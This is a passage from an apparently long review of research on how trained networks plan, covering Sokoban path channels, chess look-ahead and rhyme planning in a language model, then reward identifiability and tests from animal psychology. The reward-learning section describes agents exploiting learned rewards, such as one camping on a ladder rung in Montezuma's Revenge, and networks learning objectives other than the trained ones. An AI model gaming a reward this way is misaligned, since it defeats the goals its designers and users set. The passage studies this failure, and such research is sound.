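In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined another network with the same design and found they could read the plan without probes. Of the network's 96 channels, 59, which they call *path channels*, carry the plan. Each channel is a grid laid over the board. If a box-down channel is highly active at a square, the agent will push a box down when the box reaches that square. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others the moves after that, so the network can store two different pushes for a square that two boxes have to cross at different times.

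When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from the previous move, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. The researchers could also make the agent take a different move that they chose. Editing the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, and using probes for box movement worked in 82.5%. For the agent's own movement, editing the channels worked in 53.2% of cases and using probes worked in 20.7%. The researchers think the probes had also relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

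Because single channels show the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues could work out from the weights how the network builds it. The network's method resembles *bidirectional search*, which searches forward from the start and backward from the finish until the two searches meet.

1. *Start.* The weights that read the board activate a few squares next to each box, pointing away from it, and a few next to each target, pointing towards it.
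2. *Extend.* Other weights, the plan extension kernels, carry this activation on to neighbouring squares, one square at a time. Paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a path turns mainly when it can't continue.
3. *Stop.* Targets and obstacles contribute negative activation, which keeps a path from running past the target or into a wall.
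4. *Prune.* If a path hits a wall, the negative activation spreads back along it and removes its last few steps. Another path can then grow in its place.
5. *Select.* Where two paths would take a box in different directions from the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.
6. *Act.* The network copies the box's path into channels for the agent's own movement, finds a path from the agent to the box, and extracts the next move. Once the board shows that the move has happened, the network deletes that part of the path.

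Suppose a box can reach its target by two equally long routes, down and then right or right and then down. At first both routes appear in the path channels. The network's weights happen to favour "down" slightly, and the other route disappears within about two moves. When the researchers removed the connections through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

### Where the network stores that boxes belong on targets

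It is harder to say where, if anywhere, the network encodes that boxes belong on targets. Eight channels mostly mark the positions of targets, boxes or the agent, with targets dominating. Someone searching for a target feature would probably find these channels first, but an agent that kept boxes away from targets would need the same information about positions.

The weights in the first step come closer to the goal itself. They start a path into every target but not into ordinary floor. This difference helps make the agent push boxes onto targets, and it is a fixed property of the network. The goal was the same in all 900,000 training levels, so there would be no variation to train a probe on.

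Taufeeque and colleagues also compare the activations in the path channels to the expected value of a particular move from a particular square. Targets supply positive activation and obstacles negative activation, both spread along the paths, and the network usually follows the path with the strongest activation. The researchers therefore present the network as a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The comparison to expected value seems reasonable, but every square on a promising route gets a high activation, so the activation does not distinguish the target from the squares leading to it.

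The network also learned something different from the reward its designers chose. They gave 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and took away 0.1 for every move. If the network encoded the penalty for moving, longer paths should have weaker activations, but they don't. To show this, the researchers started the network with two unfinished paths in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares from complete. The network chose the longer path, but it chose the shorter one when the longer had three squares to go instead of two.

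The network normally takes short routes because they connect first. Someone who watched it play would have concluded that it preferred short routes, but this preference is a side effect of how paths grow, and the network does not represent it as a final goal.

Giving this agent a new goal would probably mean changing the weights so that paths start somewhere else. Marking an ordinary floor square as a target might well send a box there, but that would be closer to giving the agent a false belief about where the targets are, as with the cheese. Editing weights did redirect the Craftax agent, but that agent had only goal-conditioned reflexes. *Searching for Goals* describes retargeting as infeasible in the Sokoban environment.

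### A square two turns ahead

In Sokoban, the plan's targets are easy to confuse with the goal because both are squares on a board. In chess the goal is to win, and no square is worth reaching for its own sake. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, without the full program's search through possible continuations. The network processes a position once and suggests a move.

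In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black must take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. The researchers kept about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not, so that simple rules of thumb were less likely to be enough to solve them. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected the network's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. Then they patched activations from the changed position into the original, one square and one layer at a time.

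Patching the square of the player's *next* move, h4 in the example, had an unusually large effect on the current move. In layer 10 it reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the square of the current move and the one where the researchers had changed the position, reduced the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

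The researchers also found an attention head that often carries information from the later square back to the square of the current move. Setting that connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's 4,095 other connections together. Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. When a rook was to move next, for example, the researchers blocked the information that the "rook heads" could pass on from the square where the rook would land. In 60% of the longer puzzles, blocking the heads for the relevant piece reduced the log odds by at least 1.5. A probe could also identify the player's next move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on an untrained network.

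So the network uses information about h4 to decide whether to move a knight to g6. But h4 matters only because a rook there gives checkmate in this position, and in the next puzzle a different square will matter. Someone who didn't know the rules of chess could easily mistake h4 for the network's goal. Researchers studying a system whose purpose they don't know could make the same kind of mistake.

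### A rhyme word chosen in advance

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so they might choose a rhyme only when they reach the end of the line. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model by Anthropic, does this. Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line that compared the man's hunger to "a starving rabbit".

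To trace how the model got there, the researchers trained a second network that imitates parts of the model using 30 million features, many of which a person can name. They checked their findings by editing the original model. At the line break before the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and features for the sound of "grab it" had activated them. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" in the middle of the line, which sets up the comparison. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". Editing these features had an effect only at the line break.

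The researchers then injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One first line was about the moon and ended in "light". After the researchers injected "green", the model continued with a meadow's "verdant green", which fits the scene but doesn't rhyme.

The model plans the last word of the line before writing the line. The planned word shapes the words that lead up to it, and replacing it changes the line. It is still clearly a means, because the model chose "rabbit" to rhyme and to fit with the carrot, and would have chosen another word after a different first line. But once a word is in place, the model writes towards it even if it doesn't rhyme. Someone who saw only the poems in which "rabbit" had been replaced with "green" might conclude that ending on "green" was a final goal of the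 model.

Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed planned words in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan. They say their tracing method gives them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples come from that quarter.

A simpler experiment suggests that the effect is not limited to one model. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took first lines ending in words from two rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "sing" and words that rhyme with "light", and steered the models from one family towards the other by adding 1.5 times the difference between the families' average activations. They steered at a single token, either the last word of the first line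 or the line break. In most models, the second line rhymed with the new family about as often as it had rhymed with the first line before steering.

Maar and colleagues separate *forward planning*, which creates a representation of the later word, from *backward planning*, which uses that representation to choose the words in between. To test for backward planning, they removed the first line and the last word of the second line, then had the model fill in the missing word. Without the first line, nothing shows that the text is meant to rhyme, so if the model still produces a word from the right rhyme family, the rest of the second line must have been leading up to it. All the models did this more often than chance.

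This could happen without planning if the first line's topic carried over into the second and favoured certain words. The steering experiments help test this explanation because they change the planned rhyme but not the first line. After a line about a bird's wing, Gemma 2 9B without steering continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", which differs from the third word on.

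### Tests that separate a plan from a heuristic

A heuristic can also produce a sensible series of moves, because each move may create the situation that triggers the next. The rule-follower in the key-and-door grid reached the exit this way. Bush and colleagues call an agent a planner only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

A first test is whether the model represents the future outcome before it acts. Both examples meet this condition, since the rhyme word is active at the line break and the Sokoban paths appear before the boxes move. But this is weak evidence by itself, because behavior can be predictable without being planned, as a commuter's route home is at breakfast. A more informative test is to edit the early representation and see whether the intermediate steps change to suit the new ending, as they did in the poems.

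A plan should also adjust when an obstacle appears. Bush and colleagues give examples of the Sokoban network adapting when walls appeared or disappeared during a level, which never happened in training. A good heuristic might avoid a wall too, so the test is whether the *represented* route changes because of a problem further along.

Taufeeque and colleagues followed this in a large level where the path growing backward from the target ran into a wall. Negative activation spread back from the wall, the path shrank, and a new one grew from an earlier junction and solved the level. When the researchers forced the activation at the wall to be positive, the network kept the original path and planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated this in 512 levels, at points where a planned path was about to weaken next to a negative square. Reversing the negative activation prevented the weakening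 in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because negative activation also has other functions in those channels, such as choosing between paths.

More computing time should improve a plan, whereas a fixed rule gives the same answer however long it runs. Bush and colleagues made the Sokoban agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers, and the plans they decoded came steadily closer to what the agent later did. Earlier research on this kind of network had found that feeding it the first observation ten times raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra time at about the time its plans became easy to decode.

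This test doesn't work on Leela's network because the network processes each position only once, and the rhyme experiments did not vary computing time. Of the three, the evidence is therefore most complete for the Sokoban agent.

### Pattern-matching that looks like look-ahead

Pattern recognition could explain part of this evidence without any planning. After training on huge numbers of games, a chess network may have learned to sacrifice the knight whenever it detects a certain arrangement of knight, pawn, rook and king. Detecting that pattern would require information about h4, because the sacrifice works only if the rook can reach that square. Patching h4 would then change the network's choice even if the network never represented the rook's later move.

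One detail in the work by Jenner and colleagues gives this some support. In 83% of their puzzles, up from 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects are weaker in the remaining puzzles, and the researchers suggest that some parts of the network may specialise in sacrifices. They didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play.

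Cruz (2025) partly answers this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, which reports that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, uses similar mechanisms for different future moves, and considers more than one line of play. A memorised pattern would not need a mechanism that works at several distances. But Cruz also finds that the look-ahead depends heavily on the position, so the network may use simpler rules in some positions.

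The two explanations can also overlap. If the network recognises a familiar combination, recalls the whole sequence and acts on it, then it has a plan, although it didn't search for one.

Maar and colleagues discuss a more general objection about language models, that a system that uses the same amount of computation on every token can't be doing principled reasoning. Several studies have also found that language models are poor at writing out explicit plans. Maar and colleagues reply that simple, heuristic planning is still possible. People are limited planners too, yet they prepare words before saying them, and choosing a rhyme a few words early doesn't require much. Their reply seems right, but it also means that the rhyme experiments provide little evidence about whether models can plan a long project.

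The sceptical explanation fits the Sokoban network least well. Each of its extension weights is a simple local rule, and the network builds its route by applying these rules repeatedly. It trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but after the researchers multiplied some of its weights by 1.2, it solved a 40 × 40 version of the backtracking level, which seems hard to do with a stock of memorised patterns. Still, Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain why moving the agent's starting position by one square sometimes changes which plan the network picks.

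### Plans that the network does not follow

A network may also find a good plan and then do something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, again studied Leela's network, applying the final output stage to each layer in turn to see which move the network would have chosen there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. In 45.6% of these *forgotten puzzles*, the winning line ends in checkmate.

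The network still looked ahead on the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the experiments by Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles, the square of the later move still mattered and a probe could still read the move, though the causal effects were somewhat smaller. But 87.3% of the puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network had replaced the winning move with a quiet one. The later layers increasingly favoured safe play over aggression. Steering against this tendency recovered the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

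Sandmann and colleagues conclude that a learned preference for safety overrides the plan. That is plausible, but the steering result is not decisive. Most of these puzzles involve a sacrifice, so an edit that makes the network more aggressive in general would recover the solutions to many of them, regardless of what caused the override.

If they are right, the network treats safety much as the apple-collecting agent treated shields. A safe king normally helps to win the game, but here the network plays safe and misses a win. A separate output of the network estimates who will win, and in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles it gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. This estimate does not decide the move in these positions, though a researcher who found it might reasonably take it for the network's goal.

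## Why behaviour in one environment cannot separate means from ends

Leela's network outputs an estimate of who will win, which is an expected value. Any agent that looks ahead may contain a similar signal, which will be high at useful intermediate states as well as near the goal. Reinforcement learning theory defines exactly how such a signal differs from a goal, and explains why watching an agent in one environment can't reveal the difference.

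### Three reward functions, one route

Most reinforcement learning *discounts* later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. The expected value of a state s is then

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …] = E[r₁ + γV(s′)],

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for the next steps, s′ is the next state, and E is an average over anything left to chance.

Let γ be 0.9, and reduce the key-and-door grid to three states: the start, the key and the exit. The key is one step from the start, the exit is one step from the key, and the round ends at the exit. Three agents have different rewards:

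- Agent A, the exit-seeker, gets 10 for reaching the exit and nothing for the key.
- Agent B gets 9 for the key and 1 for the exit.
- Agent C gets A's reward plus a bonus, which pays 9 on the step to the key and takes 10 back on the step from the key to the exit.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, start to key | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Reward, key to exit | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward, start straight to exit | 10 | 1 | 10 |
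| Expected value at the key | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Discounted total via the key | 9 | 9.9 | 9 |
| Discounted total going straight | 10 | 1 | 10 |

While the door is locked, an agent must fetch the key to earn anything, so all three fetch it and then leave. Once a direct path opens from the start to the exit, A can earn 10 by going straight or 9 by fetching the key first, so it goes straight. B can earn 1 by going straight or 9.9 by fetching the key first, so it still fetches the key. C goes straight like A, because it never picked up the key and so has no bonus to give back.

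Nobody who had seen only the locked grid could have predicted this. Looking inside the agents might not have helped either, since all three can contain a signal that is high at the key. In A, this signal is an expected value of 10, which comes from being one step from the exit. In B and C, it is a reward of 9. But B makes a detour for the 9 points and C doesn't, so even someone who correctly identified C's signal as a reward could wrongly conclude that the key was one of C's final goals.

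### Why C's bonus cancels and B's does not

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a bonus like C's never changes which behaviour is best. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the general form, called *potential shaping*. Assign any number Φ(s), its potential, to each state s, with 0 for states that end the round. Then add

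γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every step from s to s′. The theorem says that the optimal ways of acting stay the same in every environment.

C's bonus comes from a potential that is 10 at the key and 0 everywhere else. The step to the key adds 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and the step from the key to the exit adds 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. Going straight to the exit adds nothing.

To see why the theorem holds, add up the discounted bonuses along a route through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

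[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential after Φ(s₀) is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is −Φ(s₀). All routes from the same starting state therefore gain or lose the same amount, and their ranking doesn't change. On C's route through the key, the bonuses come to 9 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0. Walking back and forth between the start and the key would earn nothing either. The potential has to be 0 at the exit because otherwise the agent would finish the round with a bonus that no later step would cancel, and the size of this bonus would depend on the route's length.

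B's reward differs from A's by +9 at the key and −9 at the exit. These differences total 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9 on the route through the key and −9 on the direct path. They therefore favour the key route by 9.9 points, which is enough to change what B does once both routes are open. Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse, that any bonus that isn't potential shaping changes the best behaviour for some environment and some original reward.

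So whether the key is a final goal depends on whether any of the reward for reaching it remains after all later deductions. Even the boundary between reward and expected value is partly a matter of bookkeeping. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares an agent that receives a shaping bonus with one that gets no bonus but starts training with correspondingly different estimates of how good each action is. The two make the same updates throughout learning and, for a broad class of ways of choosing actions, behave indistinguishably, so someone watching every step of their training couldn't tell which one received the bonus.

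### Paying for expected value at every step

C's bonus is harmless because it pays only for changes in potential. Lingering at the key would cost C a point per step, since 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. Things go wrong when an agent receives the expected value itself, again and again, as though it were reward. Marklund and colleagues call this *conflation*. A stand-in reward r̂ conflates the true reward r with the optimal expected value V* if

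c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*

for some positive number c, some number k and some β above 0 and up to 1. Here c and k only allow for a different scale and starting point, while β is the degree of conflation. V* is undiscounted in their setting and counts how far future rewards exceed the agent's long-run average.

In the three-state example above, the agent spends most of its time in a waiting state with a reward of 0, because it has only a small chance ε of leaving at each step. When it leaves, it enters the penalised state, a stepping stone with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to a prize with a large reward M. After the prize, it returns to the waiting state.

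For example, with M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a full lap lasts 102 steps on average (100 waiting, one on the stepping stone and one at the prize) and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step. No other way of acting earns more per step. Relative to the waiting state, V* is about 97 at the stepping stone and 99 at the prize. Their rewards are −1 and 100, but their values are almost equal because the stepping stone is one step from the prize.

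Now let β be 0.05, so that the stand-in reward is 95% true reward and 5% expected value. The prize still gets about 100 points, but the stepping stone gets 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 97 = 3.9. An agent that stays on the stepping stone collects 3.9 points per step, while an agent that keeps doing laps collects about 104 points in 102 steps, or 1.02 per step. The best policy under the stand-in reward is therefore to stay on the stepping stone forever, which earns −1 per step under the true reward, the lowest any policy can earn. With these numbers, staying becomes the best policy under the stand-in reward once β is just over 2%.

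The error does so much harm because the agent can collect a small wrong reward all the time but the large right one only rarely. If it could leave the waiting state at once, a lap would take three steps and the same 5% would do no harm. Marklund and colleagues conclude that an environment is susceptible if its most rewarding states are hard to revisit and it also has easily revisited states with high expected value but below-average reward. The small grid has no states of the second kind, because B can pick up the key only once a round. By A's standards, B's detour loses only one point.

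Marklund and colleagues study rewards that an algorithm learns from people's choices. Suppose someone who shares A's goal watches two short clips of the locked grid. In one, the agent steps to the key, and in the other it stays at the start. Neither clip contains reward, but the person prefers the first because it ends in a better position. The usual learning algorithm is built on the assumption that people judge only the rewards within a clip, so it assigns reward to reaching the key itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each comparison is between single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals the expected value plus a constant, however much data there is. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and expected value.

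Marklund and colleagues give an example from earlier Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level, after which the game ends. An agent trained on a learned reward stayed on the top rung of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues admit that their definition is probably too strict for such cases, because a real learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and expected value. Their theorem about the worst outcome covers only the three-state example.

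A reward can reflect the future without being dangerous. Knox and colleagues studied rewarding an agent with the *advantage* of each action, which is how much worse the action is than the best one available. By the shaping theorem, this doesn't change the best behaviour, because on average the advantage is the reward plus a shaping bonus whose potential is V*. But when a learned reward only approximated the advantage, agents trained on it did badly in several environments.

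### From learned rewards to features in a network

The definition of conflation also applies to features, with little change. Suppose a researcher finds a feature that is high in states that are good for the agent, and calls it "what the agent wants". The feature could track only reward, only expected value, or a mixture of the two, and its activity at the key fits any of these. The same ambiguity will affect the "value axis" in language models.

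The result about the worst outcome applies only partly here, because it concerns an agent that maximises the wrong reward. A researcher who mislabels a feature only makes a wrong prediction, such as that A will fetch the key even when the door is open. The damage could be as bad as in the three-state example if someone then trained another system with the feature as its reward, and that system could reach the stepping stones more easily than the goal.

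A researcher with access to the network also has an option that is not available to someone who only observes choices. The formula for expected value can be rearranged. If the agent's step from s to s′ leaves nothing to chance, the reward for that step is

r = V(s) − γV(s′).

In the locked grid, A's expected value is 9 at the start and 10 at the key, so its reward for reaching the key is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. B's expected value is 9.9 at the start and 1 at the key, so its reward is 9.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 9. We could therefore tell A from B by reading the expected value in these two states, without unlocking the door.

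This calculation requires an accurate feature and the right discount. A researcher who assumed that γ was 0.8 would calculate 9 − 0.8 × 10 = 1 and conclude that A wants keys slightly. If the feature read 5 points too high in every state, the result would be 14 − 0.9 × 15 = 0.5 instead of 0. The feature must also drive the agent's choices, which the estimate in Leela's network did not do in the forgotten puzzles. The calculation gives 9 for both B and C, so to tell them apart the researcher would also have to check the step from the key to the exit, where C's reward is 0 instead of 10.

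A feature that encodes only which way the agent is about to go can't help separate means from ends, because it contains no more information about the agent's reward than the agent's moves do. Skalse and colleagues show more generally that anything computed from an ambiguous source is at least as ambiguous as the source. A network also doesn't need a separate representation of reward. To act well, A only has to identify the best move, so a researcher could search its activations thoroughly and find expected values but no reward.

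### How much one environment leaves open

Inferring a reward from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) work out exactly which rewards remain possible after observing behaviour in a single environment. Their agent chooses its actions partly at random, with better actions exponentially more likely. The observer knows everything about the environment, including the discount, and has watched long enough to know exactly the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each state s.

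Even then, Cao and colleagues prove, the observer can pick *any* function v of the states and find a reward that produces the observed behaviour and has v as its expected value. That reward is

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where λ measures how random the agent is and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. A count of the unknowns shows why this has to happen. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k numbers. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the behaviour supplies only n × (k − 1) numbers. That leaves n missing, one for each state, and they are exactly the expected values.

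One solution sets v to 0 everywhere, which makes the reward λ log π(a | s). The agent is then rewarded directly for each action it tends to take and has no reason to plan ahead. Every step towards the exit is an end in itself for this agent, yet it fits the observations just as well as an agent that takes every step in order to reach the exit. According to Cao and colleagues, many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly assume this kind of short-sighted agent.

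Whether the ambiguity matters depends on how the answer will be used. Skalse and colleagues group all the rewards that fit a given set of data equally well, then ask whether every reward in a group leads to the same answer to the question of interest. In the locked grid, A, B and C are in one group. There is no need to tell them apart to predict what the agent will do in that grid, but predicting what it will do when the door is open requires separating B from A and C.

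### What further environments can reveal

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the ambiguity that more experiments could remove from the ambiguity they could not. Multiplying all rewards by 2, or adding 5 to each, never changes what an agent does, but this hardly matters because it only changes the units. An agent that gets the same reward everywhere could also behave in any way, so no experiment can rule out that an agent is indifferent. How much of the remaining ambiguity can be removed depends on which environments the researcher tries.

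In one example, an agent always takes a shortest path to a square x, and some of these paths pass through a square y. The agent may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at y. Its behaviour after the walls are moved shows that y is rewarding too. In another maze, where x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, the agent goes to y, which gives an idea of how the two rewards compare.

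If researchers can create any environment they like, Amin and Singh show that they can recover the whole reward apart from its units:

1. Offer the agent choices between pairs of states until the best and the worst are known.
2. For each other state, let the agent choose between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state.
3. Adjust the odds until the agent has no preference. The odds then give the state's reward.

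Agent B's reward is 1 for the exit and 9 for the key, so it would be indifferent between the exit and a gamble with a 1 in 9 chance of the key and otherwise nothing. One environment can test many states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

More realistically, researchers may be able to add walls to a maze but not to move an agent from one corner to another at will. Amin and Singh simulated this on 10 × 10 grids, with a reward of 10 on one square, 1 on five others and 0 on the rest. With a single maze, even the best of many reward estimates was off by more than 5 points on its worst square. The estimates were much more accurate when an algorithm chose each new maze based on how many of the remaining candidate reward functions it could rule out.

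Cao and colleagues can determine a reward up to a constant by observing it in just two environments, if these have different discounts or sufficiently different rules for how actions change the state. Adding a side exit to the locked grid shows the effect of changing the discount. The exit is next to the start, ends the round and gives all three agents a reward of 6. With γ at 0.9, the route through the key is worth 9 to A, 9.9 to B and 9 to C, so they all ignore the side exit. With γ at 0.5, it is worth 5 to A, 9.5 to B and 9 to C, so A takes the side exit while B and C still go for the key. C behaves like B here because its bonus cancels only at the discount it was designed for.

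These results seem to conflict with the shaping theorem. If A and C behave alike in every environment with the same discount, changing the environment should never tell them apart. The results differ because they restrict which rewards are allowed. Amin and Singh attach rewards to states, so reaching the exit must give the same reward from anywhere, but C gets 0 when it arrives from the key and 10 when it arrives from the start. Cao and colleagues attach rewards to a state and an action, and assume that these rewards stay the same when the rules change. C's bonus depends on where the action leads, so opening the door changes it. Both results therefore exclude agents like C when the rules change. This exclusion matters little for predicting behaviour, since A and C do the same things, but it matters to anyone who wants to know which reward a network contains.

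### Assumptions that trained networks break

These results describe an ideal agent, and several of their assumptions fail for real networks.

The agent has to act optimally, apart from a known amount of randomness. The apple-collecting agent that kept picking up shields after the monsters were gone was probably not optimal for any reward its designers would recognise. A method that assumes optimality rules out the explanation that the agent was acting on an outdated expected value, so it has to assign a reward to the shields. The rule-follower would also be assigned a reward, because Cao and colleagues' formula yields one for any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring. Finding a reward that fits therefore does not show that the agent pursues anything.

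The reward must also stay the same from one environment to the next. If an agent has several context-dependent goals, as the maze network seemed to, moving the walls may change which goal is active, in which case results from different mazes can't be combined to infer a single reward. Changing the discount is even harder, because training builds it into the network's weights and researchers usually can't adjust it afterwards. Training a second network with another discount produces a different agent, which may not have learned the same goal.

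Finally, the agent has to know how its environment works. If A doesn't notice that the door is open, it will fetch the key just as B does. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives some reason to expect such knowledge, because it proves that an agent able to handle a sufficiently wide range of tasks must have a model of its environment encoded in its policy. But the proof covers only fully observable environments and doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. It also doesn't guarantee that an agent that has learned a single task has such a model.

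Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show how much uncertainty about an agent's behaviour can come from its beliefs alone. They assume that the agent maximises a known score and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where researchers have observed it, then ask what it will do in a new one.

Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for patients whose blood pressure may be high or normal. Researchers want to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on every probability the researchers could have observed. In one model, treatment 1 helps 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 helps 20%. In the other, treatment 1 helps 40% and treatment 0 helps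 80%. The researchers can't know which model the system has learned, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose.

Bellot and colleagues can still calculate limits. For each treatment, they work out the smallest advantage that the system could believe the treatment has over the other, on a scale from −1 to 1. If this were above 0 for one treatment, they could be sure that the system would not choose the other.

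| What the researchers know | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The system's beliefs were exactly right where they observed it | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its beliefs were only approximately right | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Its own objective counts at least 90% of the measured successes as successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Its own objective may be unrelated to the measured one | −1 | −1 |

None of these limits is above 0, so the researchers can't exclude either treatment, although the first three rows exclude some extreme beliefs. Observing the system in several environments gives tighter limits. However, if the researchers and the system know only that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, the limits return to −1 regardless of the earlier observations.

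The last row is the most relevant to goals. Researchers usually look for a final goal inside a network because the network may have learned a different objective from the one it was trained on. Bellot and colleagues can still make predictions if the two objectives are statistically related and we know how closely. If nothing is known about the relationship, past behaviour gives no information about what the agent will prefer in a new environment.

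Uncertainty about an agent's beliefs also makes its goals harder to infer, and vice versa. Amin and Singh, like Cao and colleagues, take the agent's knowledge of its environment as given and infer its reward. Bellot and colleagues mostly take the objective as given and ask what the agent might believe. When an agent fetches the key although the door is open, a researcher knows neither its beliefs nor its goal. Before concluding that the agent wants the key for its own sake, the researcher needs separate evidence that it has noticed the open door, such as a probe that passes the earlier checks or previous rounds in which the agent used open doors competently.

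## Testing for ends by breaking the link between means and end

Psychologists have the same problem with animals. A rat that keeps pressing a lever may want what the lever brings, may be acting from habit, or may not have noticed that something has changed. To find out which, psychologists change one link between the action and its outcome and see whether the rat still presses the lever. The method also works on an agent in a grid, where a researcher can monitor a target feature at the same time.

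### Making the outcome worthless

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food, and also gave them a second type whether or not they pressed. The researchers then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, but got no food for it, the group averse to the earned food pressed less than the control group.

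Psychologists call this *outcome devaluation*. They withhold the food during the test because a rat that received it could learn that pressing now leads to something nasty. Without food, the rat has to combine what it knows about the lever with what it now thinks of the food. The control group rules out the explanation that any aversion makes rats press less, and a later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

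If a rat presses as much as before, psychologists call the pressing a habit. The lever triggers the press and the outcome plays no part, much as in a heuristic. *Place vs. Response Learning* describes how researchers have used the same test in mazes to find out whether a rat turns a corner out of habit or because it is heading for the food.

If an agent still fetches the key after the exit is made worthless, a psychologist would call this a habit, but an agent that wanted the key for its own sake would do the same. To tell the two apart, the researcher has to make the key itself worthless. For example, training might include grey keys that bring no reward. A key-collector would then leave a grey key alone, while an agent that walks to the nearest distinctive object would still fetch it.

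### Giving the outcome away

Another classic experiment, *contingency degradation*, leaves the outcome as attractive as before but makes the action unnecessary. In the typical version, described in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, an animal learns to press a lever for food and then gets the same food whether it presses or not. It starts to press less. The standard measure of how much an action A matters for an outcome O, which appears in *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, is

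ΔP = P(O | A) − P(O | not A).

In *Cortical glutamate and GABA are related to compulsive behaviour*, people pressed a space bar for a 60% chance of winning 20 pence. At first they won only by pressing, so ΔP, the amount by which pressing raised the probability of payment, was 0.6. The researchers then added free payments, with a probability of 30% in one block and 60% in the next, which lowered ΔP to 0.3 and then to 0. At 0, pressing no longer raised the chance of payment, though the money was still worth having.

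An animal might also press less because it has had enough of the reward in general. *Controlling one's world* controls for this with marmosets that had learned two actions, each of which earned a different juice. The researchers compared how often the marmosets performed an action when the juice it earned was also given for free with how often they performed it when the other juice was free.

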